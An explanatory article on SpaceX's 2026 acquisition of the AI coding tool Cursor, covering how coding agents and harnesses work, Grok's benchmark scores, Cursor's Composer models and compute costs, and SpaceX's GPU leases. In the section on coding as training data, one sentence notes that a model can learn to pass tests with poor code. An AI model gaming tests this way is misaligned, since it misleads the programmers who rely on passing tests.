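# Why SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding

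## The companies, the products and the course of the deal

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of artificial intelligence. Michael Truell and three co-founders started its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, in 2022. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, completed its purchase of Anysphere for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had by then owned the AI laboratory xAI for six months. xAI makes the Grok large language models, which lagged those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, especially at writing code. SpaceX bought Anysphere to catch up, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*.

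### What Cursor is

Programmers write code in an editor, a program similar to a word processor. Microsoft's VS Code is a popular editor whose source code is open, so anyone may copy it and build a different product on the copy, which programmers call a fork. Cursor began as a fork of VS Code with AI features at its core. *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), by the financial data firm PitchBook, credits Cursor's popularity to its user interface and its openness to different companies' models. Its similarity to VS Code probably helped too, since VS Code users could switch without learning a new tool.

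Cursor's early product mostly completed code that the programmer had begun to type. In its notice of the closing, Cursor (2026) described moving from that to "AI teammates" that take on real work. By June, according to Deutscher (2026) in *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*, Cursor could split a complex task into smaller steps and assign each to a different agent, which worked in its own sandbox, a walled-off computer in the cloud. People use it to build whole modules of an application or to rewrite old code in a new language. Giving an agent instructions is also more practical on a phone than typing code, and according to the jobs site Simplify, Cursor released a public test version for the iPhone on 29 June.

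Cursor sells subscriptions to individuals, whose "Pro" plan is $20 a month, and to companies for their staff. Subscribers can choose among models from several companies, including Cursor's own Composer family, which dates from late 2025. Cursor aims to support every leading model, and its engineers adapt the product to each one. *Working with agents*, Cursor's short course for users, explains that some models tend to type commands and others need more explicit instructions. OpenAI supplied Cursor with models under contract while selling a competing coding product to the same programmers.

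### How a coding agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Training is the costly process that creates the model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so it relies on surrounding software that engineers call the harness. The harness holds the instructions, gives the model a set of tools, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes a coding agent as a model plus a harness.

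Take a small bug from UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from August 2026. A program crashes whenever someone searches for nothing. The programmer types one request: empty searches should print "no results" and end normally, and other searches should work as before. The work then runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with standing instructions about the project and a list of available tools.
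2. The model replies with a command to search the project for the code that handles empty queries. The harness runs the command and returns the matching lines.
3. The model calls for the tests that cover empty searches. The harness runs them, and the error message shows where the crash occurs.
4. The model writes new versions of the faulty lines, and the harness saves them to the file.
5. The model calls for the tests again. If one fails, the harness returns its output to the model for another attempt.
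6. Once the tests pass, the model stops calling for tools and writes a short account of the work. The programmer reads the changed lines and the test results, then accepts or rejects the change.

Files on the disk change only when the harness acts. Each reply from the model is a separate round of inference, so even this simple repair takes at least five rounds, compared with one for completing a line. Larger jobs take far more, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent chaining dozens of actions. The move from completing lines to running agents therefore increased how much computing a single customer could use in a day.

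Definitions of "harness" vary slightly. Cursor's course counts the model as one of a harness's three parts, along with instructions and tools. Anthropic excludes the model, and so does Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, which defines a coding harness as the scaffold that manages code context, tools, execution and feedback. The narrower definition is more useful for understanding this purchase, because Cursor had a popular harness and SpaceX had a model that needed one.

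Two products can run the same model and differ a good deal in what they get done, because their harnesses differ. In an experiment included in the UT Austin slides, the software company LangChain changed its harness but kept the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from requiring the agent to run a check on its code before declaring the job done; the earlier version had reread its own work, judged it fine and stopped. LangChain was tuning its own product against a known test, so the 13.7-point gain may overstate what a harness adds in ordinary use. It also didn't vary the model, so the experiment doesn't show which half of Osmani's equation matters more.

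### Claude Code and Codex

The two products that SpaceX most needed to match come from companies that make both the model and the harness. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its Claude models. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and is also available through a desktop app, editor extensions and the office chat program Slack. It can search and edit files across a whole project, run the tests and record the finished change. Codex is OpenAI's counterpart. A programmer opens a project folder in the terminal or a desktop app and describes the result they want. The research firm Sacra argues in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that a shift from AI help inside the editor to agents that do the whole job from the terminal forced Cursor to put training its own model first. Microsoft also sells a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, as does Google, with Jules. xAI had its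 own terminal agent, called Grok Build.

### How a rocket company came to own an AI laboratory

Musk founded xAI in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Musk controlled both companies in each deal. Through the second deal, SpaceX acquired Grok, the stream of posts on X, and Colossus, xAI's data centers in and around Memphis. It later renamed xAI to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI.

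SpaceX gave its reasons for owning an AI laboratory in the prospectus for its share sale, amended on 1 June (*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It wrote that demand for AI computing is growing faster than power supply on Earth, and that satellites in near-constant sunlight could run models on solar power. SpaceX has the rockets to launch such satellites and, in Starlink, a network to connect them to users. It expected to begin deploying the satellites as early as 2028.

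The purchase of Cursor fits a different idea in the same prospectus, vertical integration. SpaceX wanted to own the computing infrastructure, the models that run on it and the applications that people pay for. It already had a great deal of the infrastructure. In the first three months of 2026, its AI business accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending and $818 million of its $4.7 billion in revenue. Measured by capital spending, SpaceX was mostly an AI company before it bought Cursor.

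### The course of the deal

The purchase closed a little under four months after the first announcement, and two later events are relevant to how it has turned out.

- 21 April 2026: SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or else to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) presented the option as part of an effort to catch up in coding tools.
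- 12 June: SpaceX's shares began trading on the stock market, a day after the company priced them at $135, by the dating of Tech Jack Solutions.
- 16 June: SpaceX disclosed a binding merger agreement with Anysphere.
- 14 August: The deal closed, and Anysphere became a SpaceX subsidiary.
- 30 November: SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The product kept the agent harness that had made it popular, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported.
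- 2 December: OpenAI agreed to keep its models in the product. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, describes the agreement as a reversal of a cutoff that OpenAI had announced in August.

Cursor's new name, Grok Build, can cause confusion because xAI's terminal agent already had it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* that the former Cursor has been the Grok Build desktop app since 30 November, and that the older terminal agent has become its companion.

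SpaceX and Cursor also began working together months before the purchase closed on 14 August. Under the April agreement, SpaceX was to supply Cursor with computing power and the two were to improve Grok jointly, whether or not a purchase followed. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) quotes a June statement in which SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor "for the past few months". Grok 4.6, which Cursor offered as an early look at what the two could build, came out two days before the closing. SpaceX was therefore getting some of what it wanted from Cursor before it owned the company, and a before-and-after comparison that starts on 14 August would miss this.

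### The case for the purchase

SpaceX made four claims for the deal in its June prospectus, when it held only the option to buy Cursor. It said that working with Cursor would improve Grok and might produce new models. It said that Cursor's records of programmers at work, such as their prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about how to structure software, would make good training material. It also expected Cursor to put Grok in front of programmers inside a tool they already used heavily. Finally, it said that its data centers could make Cursor faster and better, while coding agents would give those data centers steady inference work. Even though SpaceX was selling shares at the time, it hedged, writing that it "expected" the data to help and that the collaboration "may" widen distribution. PitchBook's analysts also thought SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, data and distribution, but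 they called the deal a bet that computing power is what limits a product's success. SpaceX's claims also depend on one another. The data is worth its price only if it yields models that programmers prefer, and Cursor's customers help Grok only if they choose it from a menu that also lists its rivals.

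## Why coding mattered to SpaceX and how far behind xAI was

By mid-2026, coding was one of the few uses of generative AI that made money, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and OpenAI led in AI coding, and xAI was well behind both.

### What makes coding a good market for AI

SpaceX explained why coding mattered in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, filed on 20 May. It wrote that software development offers well-structured data, quick feedback and frequent use in important work, and creates lasting demand for inference.

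Code suits training partly because it follows strict rules and programmers store it in systems that record each change and often the reason for it. It is also easy to check, because a program passes or fails its tests, usually within minutes, and nobody has to judge it. This helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training adjusts it toward whatever worked. A computer can grade thousands of attempts to fix a bug overnight, whereas a person has to grade each attempt at a legal brief, or a second model has to estimate that person's grade. SpaceX presumably had this in mind when it called the data from coding work "verifiable". However, tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so a model can learn to pass them with poor code.

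Coding also mattered commercially, because programmers who use an AI tool tend to use it throughout the working day, and running agents takes far more computing than chatting with Grok on X. SpaceX's existing AI users were mostly people on X. About 550 million people a month used X or Grok as of March 2026, and about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features.

SpaceX's reasons for competing in AI coding apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so they are not grounds for expecting SpaceX to win.

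### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX presented coding to investors as part of a total addressable market that it estimated at $28.5 trillion. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) breaks this down into $370 billion for space, $1.6 trillion for Starlink's internet and mobile services and $26.5 trillion for AI. Business applications make up $22.7 trillion of the AI figure, and the rest is computing infrastructure, consumer subscriptions and advertising. AI applications for businesses were therefore about four-fifths of the estimated market, although most of SpaceX's revenue at the time came from Starlink.

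A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every customer in a market, as Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) explains. This upper limit ignores competitors, the cost of serving customers and the time needed to win them, and Reuters notes that it is neither a forecast nor a valuation. Such figures are often enormous. Uber, for example, claimed $5.7 trillion when it went public in 2019. SpaceX's figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output, which Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) put at nearly $111 trillion, even though SpaceX left out China and Russia. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, less than 0.1% of its claimed market. Businesses spend far less than $22.7 trillion a year on software, so the estimate presumably counts work that people do now and AI might do later.

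Coding tools are a tiny part of SpaceX's figure for business applications. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, gives the size of the coding tools market as an estimated $7.65 billion in 2025 and a projected $22.2 billion in 2030, which is about a thousandth of SpaceX's figure. The projection looks low, since The Decoder put Cursor's annualized revenue alone at $2 billion in February 2026, but even ten times that projection would be only about 1% of SpaceX's figure.

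The $28.5 trillion is therefore poor evidence that Cursor was worth buying, though it shows where SpaceX hoped to expand. Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the market for business AI, according to Reuters, and SpaceX planned to enter it with a specialized sales force and engineers who would work inside customers' companies. Its products for those customers included Macrohard, an unfinished project with Tesla to build software agents for office work, and a business version of Grok. Because companies already paid for Cursor's coding tool, owning it would help the new salespeople reach business customers.

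### Grok's scores and Grok's users

Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs *Vibe Code Bench*, named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having a model write the code. International Business Times' *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup* reported in June 2026 that Grok 4.3, then xAI's latest model, ranked 33rd on the benchmark. By 11 November, *Vibe Code Bench* ranked the same model 98th out of 129. Both ranks can be right, because Vals AI kept adding newer models. Grok 4.3's score of 19.4% is more informative than either rank.

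*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives a model up to five hours to build a web application from scratch, using a short description written as a customer without technical training might write it. A second AI system then opens the application in a browser and tries to use it. On a small social network, for example, it might create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. Each such sequence is a workflow, and the application passes it if at least 90% of the steps succeed. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the model's score is the average over 50 applications.

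Most of the models run in the same harness, OpenHands, so the test mainly compares models and not the products around them. These are some of the scores from the November table:

| Model | Maker | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenHands | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | OpenHands | 57.6% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Cursor's own | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenHands | 20.1% |
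| Grok 4.3 | xAI | OpenHands | 19.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | OpenHands | 17.5% |
| Grok Build 0.1 | xAI | Grok Build (terminal agent) | 13.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | OpenHands | 4.1% |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score when Tran and colleagues published their results in March. Grok 4.3, which xAI released on 30 April, scored less than a third as much. The OpenAI model with the closest score to Grok 4.3's is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so xAI was roughly nine months behind on this measure. This estimate is rough because Grok 4.3's score has a standard error of 4.2 points. xAI's models were also improving quickly, with Grok 4.3 scoring nearly five times as much as Grok 4.20.

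The benchmark probably makes the gap look wider than many programmers would have found it. It tests whether models can build whole applications, while professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing ones. Score differences between models are also far larger than on SWE-Bench, a well-known test of bug fixing. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 by 2.8 points on SWE-Bench and by 42.7 points on Vibe Code Bench. The grading is imperfect too. When Tran and colleagues compared evaluators, some pairs agreed on 93.6% of steps and others on as few as 31.8%. Even allowing for these limitations, Grok 4.3 did poorly at coding, though it did better at some other kinds of work. Vals AI's *Grok 4.3* (2026) places it 32nd of 151 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning.

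xAI had been selling to programmers since at least August 2025, when it released a model called Grok Code Fast. Vals AI's *Grok Code Fast* (2025) describes it as much faster and cheaper for practical coding tasks, but significantly worse in general than Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time. Developers did use xAI's models for a while. The investor Tunguz followed their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In the autumn of 2025 xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there (tokens are the fragments of text that models work with), which rivaled Anthropic and OpenAI. By April 2026 the figure was 0.6 trillion, a fall of 90%. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and its users can switch models easily, so the drop may overstate xAI's losses elsewhere. But Cursor's users can switch easily too, and SpaceX could expect similar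 trouble with Grok on Cursor's menu unless the model got better.

### Musk's attempt to rebuild xAI

Musk first tried to fix the problem internally. On 11 February, nine days after SpaceX bought xAI, he reorganized it into four groups, including one for coding, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A month later, he wrote on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that it would rebuild from the foundations, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported.

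The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports Musk saying that xAI's coding tools simply did not work, but the words it quotes don't go that far. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* gives better evidence. It reports that, at a conference shortly before, Musk conceded that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and that the company aimed to close the gap by mid-2026.

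The Financial Times linked the upheaval to coding more directly, reporting that Musk had pushed out more co-founders because the coding unit was underperforming and had sent "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, according to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). According to the Daily Star's *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders*, which draws on the same reporting, co-founder Guodong Zhang left after Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties. Zhang had led the Imagine team, which made xAI's image generator.

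Eleven people founded xAI with Musk. Nine had left by mid-March, and The Next Web reported on 28 March that the last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, were leaving too. Kroiss had led pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Coding can't explain all of the departures. Some founders left long before 2026, and Musk told staff that some people suit a company's early stage better than its later ones. Still, xAI was losing senior researchers just as it set out to rebuild. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that about a dozen senior engineers had already left, and that Macrohard reportedly paused when its leader, another co-founder, left.

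Also in March, weeks before SpaceX announced its option to buy Cursor, xAI hired two of Cursor's product and engineering leads, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, to help with coding. Both reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder. Musk was also reading through job applications that xAI had rejected, and apologized on X to the applicants.

### Whether the deal was an admission

PitchBook called the April announcement "a clear admission" that xAI was significantly behind the other leading laboratories. It argued that xAI had not produced a leading model despite two unusual assets, the live stream of posts on X and a huge amount of computing power. If xAI's abilities had been competitive, SpaceX would not have needed to pay between $10 billion and $60 billion for an outside team to train coding models on SpaceX's machines. In PitchBook's view, the loss of the founders had made matters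 worse, and the gap was not narrowing.

PitchBook was right that xAI was behind, but Musk's own words in March and Grok's scores are stronger evidence of this than the purchase. Leading companies buy other companies too. In the same period, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Ona, a cloud platform, to support its agents, which doesn't mean OpenAI was failing at coding. PitchBook also made its remark about the gap a week before Grok 4.3, which was a large improvement but left xAI far from the top.

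Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* (2026) supports a different reading, that SpaceX bought Cursor mainly to save time. It agrees that Grok was weak at coding but stresses that Cursor had a large base of developers, along with their feedback and usage records, which xAI could not easily build for itself. Even a lab with an excellent model might want those things.

SpaceX's use of Cursor fits both accounts. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX's terminal agent now runs on Cursor's harness, though it keeps its old interface. SpaceX replaced its own harness, as you'd expect if it was buying a better product. But it also used Cursor's people to improve its model, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it wanted only a product and its users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, which came out in July, was "trained alongside Cursor".

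Composer gives some idea of what Cursor's team could do. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download and adapt, which scored slightly lower than Grok 4.3 on Vals AI's test. Composer 2.5, running in Cursor's harness, scored 49.6%. If it had the same base, Cursor's training and harness together added about 32 points to a model no better than Grok. xAI's coding model, Grok Build 0.1, scored 13.4% in xAI's own harness, the Grok Build terminal agent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training and how much from the harness, but it suggests that xAI lacked skill in both.

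The two readings are therefore compatible. Buying a product team saves a company the most time when its own team is far behind.

### Build, hire, partner or buy

SpaceX tried all four options, one after another, between February and June.

SpaceX had plenty of chips, and building its own coding tool would have left it in full control, but xAI lacked people and time. Musk's mid-2026 target left only about three months to catch up, while xAI's research staff was shrinking. The Decoder reports that xAI lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff and that Musk moved people from Starlink and Tesla to fill the gaps. Even with a better Grok, SpaceX would still have had to persuade programmers to give up tools they liked.

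Hiring brings in skill, but no users or finished product. It was also expensive. Meta reportedly offered leading researchers as much as $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web. At that rate, the $60 billion SpaceX agreed to pay for Cursor would cover 200 people. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) recounts that after the disappointing launch of its Llama 4 model, Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. That investment was about a quarter of Cursor's price, but it did not give Meta a popular coding tool.

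The April partnership would have given SpaceX much of what it wanted for Grok. PitchBook pointed out that SpaceX could borrow Cursor's engineers and know-how, apply what it learned to Grok, and pay $10 billion instead of buying the company. But Cursor would then keep its users and product and have $10 billion to spend on competing with everyone else, including xAI.

Buying Cursor was the only way to get the team, the product and the customers together. PitchBook had expected SpaceX to base its decision on how well the joint model turned out. SpaceX had 30 days after its stock market debut to decide, and by The Decoder's count it took two trading days. Grok 4.5 was still three weeks from release, so outsiders could not judge the joint work, although SpaceX could see its own results. The purchase did not guarantee that Cursor's people would stay. The last of xAI's co-founders had left within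 two months of SpaceX buying xAI.

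## Cursor's need for computing power and what SpaceX could supply

Cursor had its own reasons to want a deal. Programmers liked its product, but it depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sold competing coding tools. Cursor had begun to train its own models but did not have enough computing power to improve them much further.

### How Cursor's suppliers became its competitors

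Tunguz (2026) divides the business of coding agents into three layers: computing power, models and distribution (access to customers). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have all three. Cursor had distribution, and it paid for the other two whenever a subscriber sent a request to Claude or GPT.

Model companies usually charge by the token, with a higher price for the text a model produces than for the text it takes in. Cursor paid these charges and sold subscriptions to its users. Its costs rose as subscribers moved from completing lines of code to running agents, which use more tokens, but a fixed subscription still brought in the same amount.

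Cursor's suppliers then won over many of the same programmers, and Cursor declared a state of emergency. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualized revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, while OpenAI's Codex reached $1 billion in January.

Anthropic collected token charges when a programmer used Claude through Cursor, and the whole subscription if the programmer switched to Claude Code. It could also charge less than Cursor for the same work, because it paid only the cost of running Claude, while Cursor paid the price Anthropic charged. Cursor couldn't easily drop Claude, since many people used Cursor for its choice of models. Tunguz noted that the arrangement put pressure on Cursor's margins.

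### An illustrative subscriber

The figures in this example are assumed for illustration, except the $20 subscription, which is the price of Cursor's Pro plan. A programmer gives an agent five jobs a day for 20 working days, or 100 jobs a month. Each job takes 20 rounds of inference, and in each round the model takes in 20,000 tokens and produces 500. The monthly total is 40 million tokens in and 1 million out.

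Suppose a rival's model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Cursor can run its own model for a tenth of that.

| | Rival's model at list price | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens in | $120.00 | $12.00 |
| 1 million tokens out | $15.00 | $1.50 |
| Monthly cost | $135.00 | $13.50 |
| Left from a $20 subscription | −$115.00 | $6.50 |

Cursor loses $115 a month on this subscriber when it uses the rival's model and makes $6.50 when it uses its own. An agent resends much of the same text each round, so a discount on repeated input would reduce the loss. If the supplier took 90% off the price of four-fifths of the input, the bill would fall to about $49, still more than double the subscription. A company can also cap heavy use or charge extra for it, but that gives its heaviest users a reason to try a competitor. If the rival's model cost its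 maker a third of the list price to run, the maker could sell this much use for $45 a month without a loss, while Cursor would have to charge $135.

In this example, a $20 subscription covers the cost of running Cursor's own model only if that cost is less than about 15% of the rival's list price. The programmer also has to be happy with the model. Training adds an upfront cost. If it cost $100 million, Cursor would need about 69,000 such subscribers for a year to earn that back from what it saved on the rival's charges. An in-house model therefore suits a company that already has many heavy users, as Cursor did.

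### Composer and its Chinese base model

In its April statement, *Cursor partners with SpaceX on model training*, Cursor said it had released the first of its own Composer models less than six months earlier. For Composer 1.5, it increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. For Composer 2, it added continued pretraining, which is further training of a finished model on large amounts of text, in this case mostly code. Cursor wrote that it wanted to go much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute".

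Composer 2 shows how Cursor had economized. The most expensive part of making a large model is usually the original pretraining. The Chinese company Moonshot had already done this for Kimi K2.5 and published the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Cursor started from those. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out the work that followed:

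1. The team chose a base model. It tested candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they would run.
2. It continued the pretraining on code, mostly in stretches of 32,000 tokens and later in stretches of up to 256,000, so that the model could handle more of a large project at once. A short round of training on particular coding tasks followed.
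3. It applied reinforcement learning in a copy of Cursor's working environment, with the same tools that the model would have in the product. Besides correct code, the team rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and it penalized needless length.

The training could change every parameter, so Composer 2 was far more than a renamed Kimi, but it kept Kimi's size and basic design. It has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them, or 3%, for each token, which makes it cheaper to run than its total size suggests. According to the team, its cost per task is close to that of smaller models, or of larger models set to do less reasoning.

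The results on two tests, all in Cursor's own harness, were as follows:

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 |

Cursor made CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions, so a model it trained for such work has an advantage there. Composer 2 also did much better than Kimi on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which is also public, it scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi. The training helped most with the kind of work Cursor's customers do, as intended.

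The scores only partly support Cursor's claim that computing power was its bottleneck. A twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the CursorBench score by 6.2 points between Composer 1 and 1.5. The next step added 17.1 points, but it included a new training stage as well as more computing power, so the gain can't be credited to computing power alone. xAI had far more chips than Cursor but a weaker coding model, which also suggests that computing power isn't enough by itself. More of it would probably help Cursor because Cursor already had a training method that worked.

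Cursor appears to have assembled its computing power from several places. It spread the Composer 2 training job over GPUs (the chips that train and run most large models) in three regions, and a partner, Fireworks AI, ran the model during reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe. Reinforcement learning for agents takes a lot of computing power because each attempt is a full working session on its own virtual computer and may use tools hundreds of times. Cursor's team had to send each update of the model between sites, and devised a way to send only the changes. A company with one very large cluster would have less need for such a method.

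Using Kimi also left Cursor dependent on another company, though less awkwardly than before. Moonshot could not take back a model that Cursor had already downloaded, and it did not control Cursor's daily operations. But Cursor still needed Moonshot or someone else to keep publishing strong models. Tech Brew cited this dependence as a difference between Cursor and its rivals, which build their own foundation models. To build its own, Cursor would have to pay for pretraining from scratch or join a company that already did pretraining.

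### The size of Colossus

SpaceX put the computing power of Colossus and Colossus II at about 1.0 gigawatt in its June prospectus, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It took 122 days to bring the first cluster of Colossus into service in the shell of an old factory, and 91 days for the first cluster of Colossus II. SpaceX gave an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center.

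Chip counts vary widely. Tunguz put Colossus at 100,000 Nvidia H100s in April 2026. Tom's Hardware put the first site at more than 220,000 GPUs, and Sacra reported more than 700,000 coming into service across all the clusters. SpaceX described Colossus as equivalent to 1 million H100s, according to Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*. Some figures cover one site and others cover all of them, and SpaceX's measures performance, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100. The gigawatt figure is the safest guide because it comes from a legal filing and doesn't depend on the type of chip.

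SpaceX has kept building, with company-wide capital spending of $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Management is aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI, according to S&P Global (2026). When the deal closed in August, Cursor told its customers that it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs.

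Cursor could use SpaceX's computing power before the acquisition closed. It signed the computing agreement on 19 April, two days before SpaceX announced the option, and Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes the terms as computing in exchange for data and intellectual property, with no cash rent. Cursor used the machines for Composer 2.5, but accounts differ on which ones. Measured AI places some of Composer's reinforcement learning on Colossus II, whereas ABI Research mentions H100s, an older chip than the ones SpaceX highlights at that site. As part of the $10 billion alternative, SpaceX also agreed to pay Cursor an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" if it ended the option without buying the company. Such a promise is unusually generous for a supplier of computing power and suggests how much SpaceX wanted the joint work.

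SpaceX argued that it could also make computing cheaper. In its prospectus, it said the cost of a token depends on the model, the hardware and the energy, and claimed an advantage in the last two. But the prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that construction makes up about 30% of a data center's capital cost for most AI companies, and chips and other equipment about 70%. SpaceX bought its GPUs from Nvidia, as its competitors did, so even halving the usual construction cost would lower its total capital cost by only about 15%. Cursor could save much more by moving its subscribers from Claude or GPT to a cheaper model of its own, which saves 90% in the example above.

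### Why Cursor chose SpaceX

Cursor could have stayed independent. Days before the April announcement, it was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Futurum Group says Cursor was reportedly hours from closing the round, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading.

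At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX a month later, $2 billion would rent only about 43,000 GPUs for a year, with nothing left for staff or for the bills from model suppliers. Cursor would then have had to raise more money while competing with companies that had far more of it. SpaceX offered immediate access to a much larger fleet, and either $60 billion in stock or $10 billion at the end. The price may also have appealed to Cursor, but in both April and August the company explained the deal by its need for computing power.

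Other large technology companies could also have supplied computing power. OpenAI had even been an early investor in Cursor, according to Tech Brew. But OpenAI had Codex and Microsoft had GitHub Copilot, so either would have had a reason to fold Cursor into its own product or neglect it. xAI's own coding agent was weak, and SpaceX needed Cursor to be its main coding product. Cursor's team could therefore expect to keep more influence at SpaceX. This is an inference from the companies' positions, since Cursor's public statements don't compare buyers.

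Cursor reduced its dependence on competitors by joining another one, SpaceX, but this weakened its claim to be neutral between models. In April, Futurum Group warned corporate customers that they could no longer take that neutrality for granted and faced about six months of uncertainty over who their vendor would be.

### Anthropic and Google as tenants

Soon after promising computing power to Cursor, SpaceX signed agreements to lease a great deal of it to two of Cursor's competitors, Anthropic in May and Google in June. The Anthropic deal is worth nearly $45 billion if it runs its full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The Google deal is worth about $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

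| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Last month | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Monthly fee per GPU | About $3,850 | About $8,360 |
| Either side may leave on 90 days' notice | After the first three months | After 31 December 2026 |

Each fee per GPU is the total fee divided by the number of GPUs, so it also covers processors, storage and networking. Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic, possibly because its GPUs are newer.

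At full rates the two leases bring in $2.17 billion a month, or about $26 billion a year, which is more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Renting out GPUs produced almost all of the growth in SpaceX's AI revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. In the third quarter AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, as Gerut reported. Under the terms in the prospectus, Anthropic's fee for those three months would be $3.75 billion, about half of the total. Cursor contributed for only the last seven weeks of the quarter.

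### Whether SpaceX was short of uses for its chips

In the spring of 2026, SpaceX probably did have more chips than it could use well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune in July, described the leases as a way to rent out "unused computing capacity". Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus I may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed, and also blames its mix of chip types. When thousands of GPUs train one model, the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. User requests are separate jobs, so a mixed cluster can handle them with less waste. That would make Colossus I more useful to Anthropic for running Claude than to xAI for training Grok, although Anthropic's lease also covers part of Colossus II.

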